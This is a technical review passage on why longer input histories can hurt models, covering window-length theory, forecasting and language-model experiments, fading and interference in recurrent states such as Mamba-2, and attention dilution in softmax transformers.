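
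If estimation noise matters more than curvature, the best dimension is

d* = (a·n / (b·R))^(1/α)

With a single region, the same rule applies as before, and another coordinate helps only while its value to the forecast exceeds the noise per training case. With α = 1.5, eight times as much data makes the best dimension four times as large. The best dimension is smaller for a larger network, because the same data is divided among more regions. For a network that is small relative to its data, curvature matters more and the best dimension hardly depends on n.

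When data is scarce, the theory models the network as copying the outcome of the most similar training window. With n training cases in d dimensions, the typical distance to that window shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many cases. The best number of dimensions then grows only as ln n / ln ln n, which means it rises by about half when the number of cases goes from a thousand to a million.

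Training windows overlap, so there are fewer independent examples than windows. A series of 10,000 hours contains about 9,700 windows of 300 hours, but at most 33 that do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore take the number of effectively independent cases to be proportional to n/L, so lengthening the window also reduces the amount of useful training data.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the best forecast varies smoothly with the window, that the noise is equal in every direction, and that shortening a window acts almost like a linear projection that removes the least variable coordinates. The power law for the variances held approximately on the datasets tested, but a coordinate with little variance can still matter a lot for a forecast. A smooth power of d also cannot reproduce a sudden gain such as the one at seven days in the weekly series.

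Several of the terms are also upper bounds or rough approximations, and a sum of upper bounds can be smallest at a different window from the true loss. For small networks, the best window also depends on the assumption that the regions are uniform. Shi and colleagues calculate that with unlimited data and the best possible division into regions, the loss would keep falling as the window grew. The theory is better evidence for which way the best window moves than for how long it is.

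### Experiments on numerical series

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on public datasets with linear models, small feed-forward networks, a transformer and a convolutional network, all forecasting the next 192 steps. They varied the length of the input window while holding the model and the amount of training data fixed. Each amount of data had a best window length, which increased as they added training data.

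One comparison used the same linear model on two datasets. On ETTh1, which contains hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, the best window was more than 300 hours when the model used 11% of the training data, or roughly 940 cases. On the Exchange dataset, which contains daily exchange rates for eight countries, the best window was under 30 days with all 5,120 training cases. The best window for exchange rates therefore had less than a tenth as many steps, even though the model had more than five times as many training cases.

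Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to α, since the variance in the exchange-rate windows is concentrated in fewer coordinates. Another, simpler explanation is that a 300-hour window of electricity load covers nearly two weeks of daily and weekly cycles, whereas changes in exchange rates are hard to predict from past rates, so most of the usable information is in the latest value. The exchange rates also span 27 years, and some old relationships may no longer hold. Shi and colleagues checked for such changes in weather data and found that models trained on different tenths of the series had almost the same error (0.221 to 0.223). They do not report this check for exchange rates.

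*Beyond MSE (2025)*, a paper on a different forecasting method, reports a similar contrast. Longer windows reduced error on the transformer and weather datasets, but the exchange-rate dataset needed separate tuning. On the hourly transformer data, windows beyond 336 steps brought little further improvement.

The effect of model size also broadly matched the theory. Widening a network with one hidden layer improved its forecasts on ETTh1 but barely changed the best window length. Widening ModernTCN, the convolutional network, beyond its best size shortened the best window.

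Another experiment suggests that the loss of accuracy comes more from the amount of detail in the window than from the length of time it covers. Shi and colleagues kept the window at 336 steps but reduced its resolution, giving the network fewer values. Accuracy improved on the weather data but fell on a much larger dataset of road traffic, which probably had enough examples for the network to learn from the fine detail. They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights could help linear models on the smaller datasets but made almost no difference on the larger ones, which is consistent with the σ²/n rule.

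### Small language models

Text collections are far larger than these forecasting datasets, so it was unclear whether language models would have the same problem. In their 2025 language study, Shi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 6 layers instead of 12 on 200, 250, 300, 350, 500 or 750 million tokens of web text. They used only documents longer than the longest window, so a longer window gave the model more of the same document. For each amount of data, validation loss was lowest at an intermediate window length, which grew with the amount of data.

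A transformer uses the same weight matrices at every position, so it does not pay for a separate weight each time the window grows by one token. It does have to learn which older tokens matter in which situations, and a longer window offers many more possibilities. Shi and colleagues model the learning error as

learning error ≈ C + A(L) / n^(c/d(L))

where n is now the number of training tokens and d(L) is the intrinsic dimension of a window of length L. A longer window has a higher dimension and therefore a smaller exponent, so each increase in data helps less. If the exponent fell from 0.5 to 0.25, halving the part of the error that depends on data would take 16 times as much text instead of 4.

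The scoring method is unlikely to have caused the decline at long windows. The training program used in the experiment normally averages the loss over every position in a window, which favours longer windows, as Press and colleagues showed. But the experiment used only one architecture and apparently the same learning rate throughout, and settings that suited shorter windows could have made the decline steeper.

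An artificial task isolates the effect more cleanly. Each input has more than 500 binary digits, and the answer depends on whether two particular digits are equal. Neither digit alone helps predict the answer. Most versions of the task need only the first 100 digits. Those contain 4,950 possible pairs, while 500 digits contain 124,750. For most amounts of training data, small feed-forward networks again had a best window length, which increased with the amount of data. With little data, the best window could be too short to include all the useful digits.

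### A fixed model with more text at test time

Shi and colleagues also gave trained models different amounts of text at test time. They joined encyclopaedia paragraphs into samples of about 16,000 tokens, asked Llama-3.1-8B (an open model from Meta) a question about one of the paragraphs, and showed it only the last part of the sample. Accuracy rose until the visible part reached about 6,000 tokens and then fell. If the answers were spread evenly, those 6,000 tokens contained only about 38% of them, so most of the answers were in text the model had not yet been shown when accuracy peaked.

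They then varied how often the questions concerned distant paragraphs, using samples of up to 8,000 tokens. The best input length was generally longer when more of the answers were far back. They also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on RULER, a benchmark of artificial tasks with long texts. For most of these models, accuracy in answering questions about documents and finding common words peaked within the range of lengths tested. Accuracy in tracking the values of variables kept improving with more text. Larger models tended to peak at longer lengths, or not to peak within the range tested.

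These declines are learning error, but they are weaker evidence for a shortage of training data, because each model stayed the same while its input changed. The models may have had too few long examples in training, but they may also have trouble with distractors or the position of the answer. The experiments do not separate these causes.

### Does the limit apply to models trained on trillions of tokens?

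Large language models train on far more text than Shi and colleagues used. According to *RLP (2025)*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on over 30 trillion tokens before its developers extended its window from 4,096 to about 32,000 tokens. Those 30 trillion tokens are about 40,000 times the largest amount in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Short windows also take less compute to train, so starting with one does not show that a longer window would have made predictions worse.

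The total number of tokens may also be the wrong measure, because a model can have a very large amount of training data overall but very little for a particular distant dependence. It can learn to use text from 30,000 tokens back only from documents at least that long in which the distant text affects what comes next. *RLP* compared continued training with windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, using the same amount of computation, and got better results with the shorter window. It attributes this to its training text, which contained few long documents.

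Zhu and colleagues used more training data than Shi and colleagues did, although they tested their models on short inputs. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Shorter windows gave better results at every model size, whether or not the model could attend across document boundaries, and even without position information. But a model whose window started at a few tokens and gradually grew to as much as 32,000 did better on standard benchmarks than one trained on the same amount of text with the long window throughout, and it handled long text about as well. Some of the harm from long windows therefore comes from the order of training and can be avoided without more data.

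Uzunoglu and colleagues, who found that an intermediate window worked best when training on 10 billion tokens of long books, offer another explanation. If the window often contains the answer during training, then training does less to store the information in the model's weights, and the model does worse when the window doesn't contain the answer. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on exam questions, each with eight documents. When more of the documents came from the subject of the question, the models became better at using helpful documents but worse at answering without any. Because the number of documents stayed the same, longer inputs cannot explain the result.

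Uzunoglu and colleagues also note that long-window versions of two released model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, did worse on standard benchmarks than their short-window versions, despite having more training data. This suggests that the problem can persist in large-scale training, at least on tests that do not need the long window. Uzunoglu and colleagues regard their explanation as complementary to Shi and colleagues' account.

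Even for small models trained on the same amount of data, the best window can vary with the task and the architecture. Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, trained models with 125 million parameters on 100 million words, less text than Shi and colleagues' smallest set. Their transformers did best on grammar tests with training windows of 256 tokens or fewer, but windows of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens worked better for forming new words and for predicting how long people take to read a text. Mamba, a recurrent model, usually did best with shorter windows than the transformer. Models with longer windows were also updated fewer times during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of history length.

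At any scale, a model has to learn an effect before it can use it. But the best windows found with 750 million tokens are probably a poor guide to how much ordinary text a large model can use. Lufkin and colleagues found that large models' losses kept falling as the history doubled twelve times. A shortage of examples is more likely to matter for rare dependences across very long documents. To settle the question, researchers would need to train models at several window lengths on trillions of tokens and score them on the same targets with their full windows, which none of these studies attempts.

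### A bound on the gap between training and test loss

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, approach the cost of a long window through the generalisation gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. They consider N independent series of T items each, produced by a process with a finite memory, and prove that

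average gap ≤ (2B(1 + 2L) + log m) × √( τ · I(S;W) / (2NT) )

Here B is the largest absolute score the model can give an item before the softmax, and m is the number of possible items. I(S;W), the mutual information between the training data S and the trained model W, measures how much the model depends on the particular sample. τ is larger when the influence of past items fades more slowly, because neighbouring items then provide less new information.

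The window length L appears because changing one item can affect the prediction of that item and up to L later predictions whose windows contain it. With B = 5 and m = 20, the factor in front of the square root rises from 213 at L = 10 to 2,013 at L = 100. With everything else fixed, keeping the same guarantee would take about 90 times as much data.

A refined version treats the last L items as a single state and removes L from the front:

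average gap ≤ (2B + log m) × √( τ′ · I(S;W) / (2NT) )

The length still matters through τ′, the corresponding forgetting time for the whole window. Completely replacing a window of L items takes L steps, so the definition implies that τ′ is at least 4L. This bound therefore grows at least as fast as √L if I(S;W) does not change.

Kavian and colleagues bound a related gap in the rate of predictions that fail to put the correct item ahead by a chosen margin. The bound grows as L³ for a linear predictor and L² for a simple attention model. This difference fits the models' designs, since the linear predictor needs a separate weight matrix for each lag and the attention model shares its matrices across positions. The bounds are too loose to use for choosing a window in practice. At L = 32, L² is 1,024, so even with all the other factors set to 1, the attention bound doesn't limit an error rate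 until there are more than a million training items. A growing upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual gap grows, and test loss can be lower even when the gap is larger.

Kavian and colleagues trained transformers on simple children's stories with windows from 2 to 128 tokens. As the window grew, the test loss fell over most of the range and then levelled off, while the training loss fell further, widening the gap between them. The training schedule may have caused part of this widening. All the models had the same number of updates, so if each update used the same number of windows, the models with longer windows also made more passes through the stories.

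The second experiment used ETTh2, hourly data from an electricity transformer. Kavian and colleagues divided the oil temperature into 20 levels and trained small attention models to predict the next hour's level. The test loss fell from about 0.82 with 2 hours of history to 0.73 with 32, then rose slightly with longer histories. The gap between training and test loss grew from about 0.07 at the shortest windows to about 0.17 at the longest, though it did not grow at every step.

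They then used all seven measurements in the dataset to find out how much history was useful. They compared windows from 1 to 168 hours on the same target hours, always training on earlier data and testing on later data. The average loss was lowest at 24 hours, both in this comparison and in a finer search between 20 and 36 hours. None of the longer windows gave a statistically supported improvement. The loss at 34 hours was close to the minimum (−0.228 against −0.239, where lower is better), so the result is a plateau, and the data may still contain weak dependence beyond a day. A plateau is also what one would expect if the older hours helped prediction only slightly and the error added by learning to use them roughly cancelled that benefit.

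This 24-hour result is compatible with the best window of over 300 hours on ETTh1. Kavian and colleagues forecast one hour ahead, for which the past day supplies both the recent level and the usual daily pattern. Shi and colleagues forecast 192 hours, or eight days, where a weekly pattern should matter more. The datasets and models also differ. The best window depends on the model as well as the data, so a shared length can favour one model over another. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with each at its own best window.

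## Recurrent models: what a fixed-size state keeps, loses and mishandles

A recurrent model's state has as many entries after 20,000 purchases as after 20. Old items can fade from the state, overlap with other items in it, or push it into a range of values that never occurred in training. Fading only makes the older history useless, but the other two can make predictions worse than a shorter input would.

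### Fading and vanishing gradients

Take two copies of a model whose states differ slightly, and give both the same further items. In a contracting recurrence, each item shrinks the difference to at most ρ times its previous size, where ρ is a fixed number below 1. This limits the effect of old items on the prediction:

influence of the item j steps back ≤ M × K × ρ^(j−1)

K limits how much an item can change the state when it enters, and M limits how much a change in the state can alter the prediction. Song proves the bound for a broad class of nonlinear recurrences with random inputs, measuring influence by the average linear effect of an input on the prediction. With ρ = 0.98, the bound halves about every 34 steps. It falls to 0.13 of its starting value after 100 steps and to about 0.00004 after 500.

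The same shrinkage affects training. To teach a model to store an item, the training program must calculate how a small change in the model's state when the item arrived would have altered the loss on a later prediction. It finds this derivative, called the gradient, by working back through all the updates in between, and each update shrinks it by the same factor. After 500 steps, at most about 0.00004 of the gradient remains, and the gradients from nearby predictions outweigh it. Because of this vanishing gradient problem, the model gets almost no signal that its state should fade more slowly. If every update instead stretched differences by 2%, a gradient could grow 20,000-fold over 500 steps, which would make training unstable.

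When fading is a model's only problem, its loss falls as the window grows and then levels off. Raising the maximum window length from 500 items to 5,000 wastes computation but does not reduce accuracy.

### State size and stability

Fading is a serious limitation if the best forecast depends on the distant past. Song considers forecasts in which the value j steps back has a weight proportional to j^(−α), with α above 1, and asks how well a linear state with r entries can reproduce them. Each entry can supply a weight that fades exponentially, and a sum of fast and slow exponentials can approximate a power law. The smallest possible excess error lies between two curves of the form e^(−c√r), with different constants c. The number of entries needed for an excess error of τ therefore grows as the square of log(1/τ). Cutting the excess error from 1% to 0.01% doubles the logarithm, so it takes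 about four times as many entries. The same rate holds for fractional noise.

State size is thus a fairly mild constraint for this kind of memory, as long as some entries may fade very slowly. Song's other bound covers nonlinear models in which nothing may fade more slowly than ρ allows. To reach an error of τ, such a model must satisfy

−log ρ ≤ C × τ^(1/(2α−1)) × log(e/τ)

where C is a constant. For α = 1.5 the power is one half, so apart from the logarithm, an error a hundred times smaller requires ρ to be ten times closer to 1. The model has to approach the point at which differences between states stop shrinking. Getting there is necessary but does not guarantee a good forecast.

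Song also trained small models with a fixed limit on ρ. The widest linear model left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained when the target faded exponentially at the rate ρ, 1.1% when it followed a power law, and 4.5% when it faded exponentially but more slowly than ρ. Widening the state made almost no difference in the last case. The target's slow fading was therefore a bigger obstacle than its power-law shape. The stability bound does not cover the many recent recurrent models that adjust their rate of fading to each input.

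### What LSTM language models kept

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, were the standard recurrent language models of the mid-2010s, and early networks for predicting students' answers also used them. At each step, an LSTM computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies the entries of its state by them. An entry whose gate stays close to 1 can last for hundreds of steps, which eases the vanishing gradient problem.

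Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, measured how much history LSTMs used. They trained the models on 0.9 million tokens of newspaper text and 2.1 million of Wikipedia, then limited the input to the most recent tokens at test time. Perplexity came within about 1% of its value with unlimited history once the input reached 150 tokens on the newspaper text and 250 on Wikipedia. Changing a model's size altered its perplexity but had little effect on how much history it used. Rare words benefited from more than 200 tokens of history, while words such as "the" needed only about 10.

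Word order mattered over a much shorter range. Shuffling a 20-token stretch had a large effect only within the latest 20 tokens, and shuffling everything beyond the latest 50 had no effect. But replacing those distant words with random text raised the loss, so the state still held some record of which words had occurred.

The LSTM's record of distant text was vague. For words whose earlier occurrences were all more than 50 tokens back, deleting all the distant text raised perplexity by 12%, but deleting only those occurrences raised it by 2%. The LSTM seems to have predicted such words mostly from the general subject of the text. Khandelwal and colleagues then added a cache, a separate store of past states from which the model could copy words. Without the cache, perplexity on these words was 28% higher for the newspaper text and 53% higher for Wikipedia, so the distant text contained useful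 information that the LSTM's state had not kept. But the cache made predictions worse for words with no earlier occurrence to copy, which were about 36% of the words in the newspaper text and 20% in Wikipedia.

The 200-token figure comes from truncating the input of a trained model, which can exaggerate the value of older text. An earlier LSTM by Ciprian Chelba and colleagues, trained and tested with only 13 tokens of history, came within 8% of the perplexity of a model with unlimited history. Khandelwal and colleagues' model got 25% worse when they cut its input to 13 tokens after training. However, the training sets were small, and an LSTM trained on more text might have used a longer history.

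### Interference between stored items

A model that avoids fading has to store many items on top of one another. The effect is easiest to calculate for linear attention, which drops the softmax so that a single matrix can summarise the history. Each token supplies a value vector vₜ, which is the content to store, and a key vector kₜ, by which the model can look it up. The state is the running sum

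Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

To look something up, the model multiplies the matrix by a query vector. If all keys have length 1 and the query equals the key of item s, the result is

Sₜkₛ = vₛ + Σ (kᵢ · kₛ) vᵢ, summed over all other items i

The first term is the correct value. The other terms are interference, each being another stored value scaled by the overlap between its key and kₛ. The interference is zero only if every other key is orthogonal to kₛ, and at most d keys can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. For random keys, the squared overlap averages 1/d, so with n unrelated values of equal size, the squared error is about (n − 1)/d times the squared size of the correct value. For d = 64, this ratio is 0.23 with 16 items in the state and 3.1 with 200.

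A model that only has to pick the right word from a list can tolerate some error, but each additional item it stores adds more. Interference affects recent items as well as old ones, so a long history can impair recall of something the model has just read. Plain linear attention also has no way to remove anything from its state. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Variational Linear Attention*, found that the overall magnitude of its state matrix reached about 1,600 after 1,000 tokens, while that of their own design, which corrects earlier entries, stayed below 15.

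Two common changes to the update reduce the problem:

- Forget gate: Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, where αₜ is between 0 and 1.
- Delta rule: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ, where βₜ sets the size of the correction.

The bracket in the delta rule is the difference between the new value and the value the state already returns for that key, so the model writes only the correction. Suppose a model stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The keys have an overlap of 0.6.

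| Update | Result for the first key (correct: 10) | Result for the second key (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 13 | 11 |
| Forget gate, α = 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | 9.4 | 5 |

The forget gate halves the interference in the newer item, from 6 to 3, but it also halves the older item. The 8 for the first key is 5 from the right value plus 3 from the other one. Pandey and Singh point out that a single gate weakens all directions of the state at once, so it can't discard a useless item while keeping a useful one of the same age.

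The delta rule retrieves the newest value exactly and damages the other one only slightly. It works well for replacing an outdated value, such as a customer's old address. But each write disturbs older items with similar keys, and the rule has no quick way to clear the state when a text moves to a new subject. Several recent designs, such as Gated DeltaNet, use both changes.

### How much a state can hold

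Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured the capacity of such states with random pairs of keys and values. The model reads all the pairs, then has to give the value for each key. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the number of correct answers levelled off at about one for every 32 entries in the state, whether the state had 256, 1,024 or 4,096 entries. Adding trained weights without enlarging the state made little difference. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as expected from interference. A single layer as large as those in a small language model retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token input.

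Language models make much less use of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained four recurrent models and a softmax transformer, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of web text with a window of 4,096. On ordinary tokens, the recurrent models' losses were within 0.04 of the transformer's (in natural-log units). The gap was wider on the 1.7% of tokens that complete a rare two-token phrase from earlier in the text. For DeltaNet, the model that uses the delta rule, the gap was 0.12 when the phrase had last occurred fewer than 512 tokens back and 0.46 when it was further away. Modern recurrent models are therefore still poor at recalling distant words exactly, a weakness that Khandelwal and colleagues found in LSTMs, although this barely affects average loss.

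A copying test showed that much of this weakness comes from training. DeltaNet read a passage and then had to predict each token of an exact repeat. It got 56% right for a passage of 2,048 tokens, against 95.4% for the transformer. With 4,096 tokens it got about 50%, close to its score without having read the passage. After further training on copying, with no change in state size, it reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. But that training badly damaged its general ability, and its accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

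A gentler method was to repeat some sentences in the training text and give extra weight to tokens that became easier to predict with more history. Using it for the last 20% of training closed the long-distance gap between all four models and a normally trained transformer, although average perplexity on two language benchmarks rose by 2.0.

### When a shorter input gives better answers

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, varied the amount of content while keeping the input length fixed. They gave Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model with 7 billion parameters, between 15 and 160 facts to look up, and padded every input to 1,200 tokens. Accuracy was slightly above 80% with the fewest facts and fell steadily as they added more, until the model could recall only a few. Since the length never changed, neither information fading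 over a longer distance nor an unfamiliar input length can explain the decline.

They then gave the models less text at a time. Their method splits a document into equal chunks and runs the model on each one separately, along with the question. It discards chunks that the model labels as lacking the answer, then uses the answer from the remaining chunk for which the model's first-token prediction is most certain. The overall score on LongBench, a collection of 16 tasks with long texts, rose by 14% for Falcon3-Mamba, 28% for Falcon-Mamba, 50% for RecurrentGemma and 51% for RWKV6-Finch. The gains were larger for longer documents and appeared in most types of task, including some that should require combining distant passages.

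RecurrentGemma is a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers. Its attention layers cover only nearby tokens, so information from distant text still has to pass through the recurrent state. These results do not apply to other hybrids that include some full-attention layers.

The experiment is good evidence that the extra text made these models' answers worse, but weaker evidence that interference was the reason, because selecting a chunk also removes distractors and brings the answer closer to the question. On a harder benchmark, LongBench v2, Falcon-Mamba's score rose from 2.8% to 27.7%, but the questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The score of 2.8% suggests that the model mostly failed to give a valid answer to long inputs, and with chunks it did little better than chance.

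### States that never occurred in training

Recurrent models can also fail abruptly when the input is longer than any they saw in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied this in Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent model with a forget gate that depends on the current token. In the released models, which they say were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, perplexity at each position fell at first as the history grew but became much worse further into the text. An ideal predictor could have avoided this by using only the latest 2,048 tokens, but a recurrent model has no direct way to ignore older tokens because they are already mixed into its state.

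Their explanation is the unexplored states hypothesis. In training, the state starts at zero and goes through at most 2,048 updates, so the model learns to predict only from the states that those updates produce. Longer inputs produce states that did not occur in training. In the smallest released model, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. The hypothesis also explains why more training can make the problem worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters and a training length of 1,024 began to fail on longer inputs only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size.

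To find out which tokens were responsible, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu defined Effective Remembrance, which measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change when the first t tokens are removed from the input. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 means the removed tokens had no effect and 1 is the maximum. If removing them changes the probabilities of two possible words from 70% and 30% to 50% each, the score is 0.2. In ordinary text, removing a few tokens from 8,000 positions back should change almost nothing, but it substantially changed the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The score doesn't indicate whether the old tokens helped or harmed the prediction, but the rising perplexity suggests that they harmed it.

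They then tested the hypothesis by continuing the training of released models for 100 steps, still on short sequences but with different starting states:

- Random noise helped the 370-million-parameter model slightly and did not fix the two larger ones.
- Noise with the mean and spread of real final states greatly improved the two smaller models but did not fix the largest.
- The final state of an unrelated sequence fixed all three for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.
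- The final state of the preceding part of the same document worked about as well.

The repair worked better when the starting states more closely resembled real ones. Training for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, with other sequences' final states as starting states kept perplexity from rising on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. An unrelated sequence contains nothing useful for predicting the current one, so the models must have benefited from training on that kind of state.

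A model could keep its perplexity stable by forgetting faster, so stable perplexity does not prove that it uses distant text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore also tested recall. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token inputs with the realistic noise, the 780-million-parameter model found a five-digit number anywhere in inputs of 256,000 tokens. The filler in this test repeats the same few sentences, so it takes up little room in the state. The repaired models also did better on BABILong, which places the facts needed for simple reasoning questions within long stretches of ordinary text.

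### States too large to learn forgetting

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, trace the same failure to a lack of forgetting. The Mamba-2 models they tested found a hidden number almost perfectly in inputs of up to 8,000 tokens but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the number was close to the end. Fading can't explain the loss of such a recent item. Mamba-2 has a forget gate, but some parts of the model hardly used it. In one layer, three of the eight parts examined retained more than 99.7% of the first token's original strength after 8,000 tokens, which implies a fading factor of about 0.9999996 per step.

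According to Chen and colleagues, the state is too large for the training length. If the state can hold a whole training sequence without much interference, the model can do well in training without learning to forget. In one training run with 512-token sequences, early versions of the model could find the number in longer inputs, but later versions gradually lost this ability. Chen and colleagues also trained models of various sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Models of each size handled very long inputs only if the training sequences exceeded a certain length, which rose by roughly 5,000 tokens for every additional million entries in the state. The fit is very close, but it is based on about five model sizes.

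They also found that they could improve a trained model by making it forget. One method weakened the writing of new items and multiplied the forget gate by 0.9999 at every step, which leaves 45% of an item after 8,000 steps and 4% after 32,000. The loss on long inputs fell, but the model did somewhat worse on short ones. Another method subtracted the contribution of everything before a chosen point, so the state held only a recent window.

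These results fit both explanations, because forced forgetting reduces interference but also keeps the state closer to those that occurred in training. The repair by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu is compatible with the rule about training length, even though it used only short sequences. Each sequence started from the final state of another 90% of the time, so a state could build up over ten sequences on average, or about 20,000 tokens. The models may have learned from this how to manage an overfull state. The repaired models' states were also larger than the originals' at almost every position, so a large state is not harmful in itself.

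The two papers disagree about the training length of the released Mamba-2 models. Chen and colleagues give it as 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give it as 2,048. If Chen and colleagues are right, the repair extended the usable length about 16-fold instead of 64-fold. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's main result does not depend on this figure, because they found the same kind of failure in models they trained themselves.

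### Storing items before knowing that they matter

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) suggests that limited capacity does not fully explain failed recall. It tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by telling them which name to look for before they read a phone book, so they had to store only one number from it. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books, even though the amount to store was the same.

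Mamba-2's gates use each token's vector to set how strongly that token is written into the state. The vector picks up information about the rest of the text layer by layer. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from these vectors whether an entry was the right one. The classifiers could do this after one or two layers with the extra word, but only after nearly ten without it. The gates took several more layers to reflect the difference. By then the input had passed through some of the layers that matter most for storing the number.

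They confirmed that the gates were responsible by changing them directly. When they copied the gate values for the ten digits from the run with the extra word into the run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the level of the run without it. Strengthening the gates for those ten digits made recall nearly perfect. The state could therefore hold the number, but the model had not written it strongly enough.

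This shows that capacity is not the only cause of failed recall, and Yarden and colleagues claim no more than that. Interference may still be part of the problem, since other entries can more easily obscure a weakly written number. Lindqvist and Orvieto's measurements also suggest that models fail well below their capacity. For a larger vocabulary, they found a ratio of one pair for every 36 state entries. At that ratio, a single layer of Falcon-Mamba, which has a state of 65,536 entries, could learn to hold about 1,800 pairs, but Ben-Kish and colleagues saw the model fail with fewer than 160 facts. The comparison is rough because the ratio comes from models trained specifically for recall and some of the facts were several tokens long.

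The state's size still sets a hard limit when the input is long enough. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so a state with 65,536 entries of 16 bits each can hold at most about 32,000 such numbers, however well the model selects what to store. Putting the question before the input avoids this limit, but a model that predicts the next word of a text or a customer's next purchase usually has to store information before it is clear what the prediction will require.

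## Attention models: how irrelevant items take weight from relevant ones

Softmax attention weights must sum to one, so each irrelevant item added to the window leaves less weight for the relevant ones. This effect, called attention dilution, differs from the loss in a recurrent state, where old items fade or overlap. Any accuracy lost through dilution is learning error.

Suppose that one item in a window of L matters, and that its score exceeds the score of every other item by Δ. The softmax formula then gives it the weight

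w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + L − 1)

If the relevant item's attention score is higher than each irrelevant item's by Δ = 5, the softmax gives it e^5, or about 148, times the weight of each irrelevant item. With one relevant item, that is about 60% of the total weight in a window of 100 items, but only about 1.5% in a window of 10,000.

| Window L | Weight with Δ = 5 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
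| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

Solving the formula for the gap gives Δ = ln(L − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)). To keep the weight w constant, the gap must grow with the logarithm of the window length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase. This growth is slow, so dilution is a mild problem unless the model can't widen the gap, in which case it is severe.

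### The dispersion lemma

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the gap cannot grow for ever. Their lemma concerns a softmax that divides the scores by a fixed temperature θ before taking exponentials (a lower temperature gives sharper weights). If all n scores lie between fixed limits m and M, then every weight is at most

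e^((M − m)/θ) / n

because the numerator of the softmax is at most e^(M/θ) and its denominator is at least n·e^(m/θ). As n grows, every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, including that of the best item. They also prove that the scores do have fixed limits in any transformer that reads tokens from a finite vocabulary and consists of continuous layers and softmax attention.

The length at which this starts to matter depends on the spread of the scores, M − m, so the lemma alone does not give it. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Google's Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own set of weights. In a head with that average spread, no token in the file could receive more than about 7% of the weight. But the largest spread was 14.8, and a head with that spread could still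 give one token over 99% of the weight in a window of 10,000 tokens.

Models show the predicted 1/n decline over ordinary lengths. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put a fixed instruction or learned prefix before a text to control its sentiment or topic, and tracked the total attention weight on that prefix as the model wrote. The weight fell roughly in inverse proportion to length, as the formula implies if the average exponentiated score of the prefix tokens stays within a fixed multiple of the average for the other tokens. In 512-token outputs, the first half had the requested sentiment in 92% of cases and the second half in 75%.

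Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Each set used in training had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, which is close to guessing. The attention weights spread out as the sets grew, as the lemma predicts.

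Dilution was probably not the only cause, because larger sets also make the task harder. The priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the top two differ by about 0.06 on average among 16 items and by 0.0002 among 4,096. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained 20 similar networks and found that their scores favoured some classes slightly, by the equivalent of 0.002 to 0.006 in priority. This made no difference with 16 items but decided the outcome with thousands. When Mohsenvand gave all the weight to the highest-scoring item, which removes dilution completely, the networks were still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096. (They were less accurate than the original network, so the balance between the two causes may have differed there.)

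### A test with a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution at much greater lengths. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, to read a collection of short documents followed by a search query, then output the four-digit code of the document that answers the query. They trained it on collections of 256 documents and tested it on collections of 500 to 10,000, or roughly 45,000 to 950,000 tokens.

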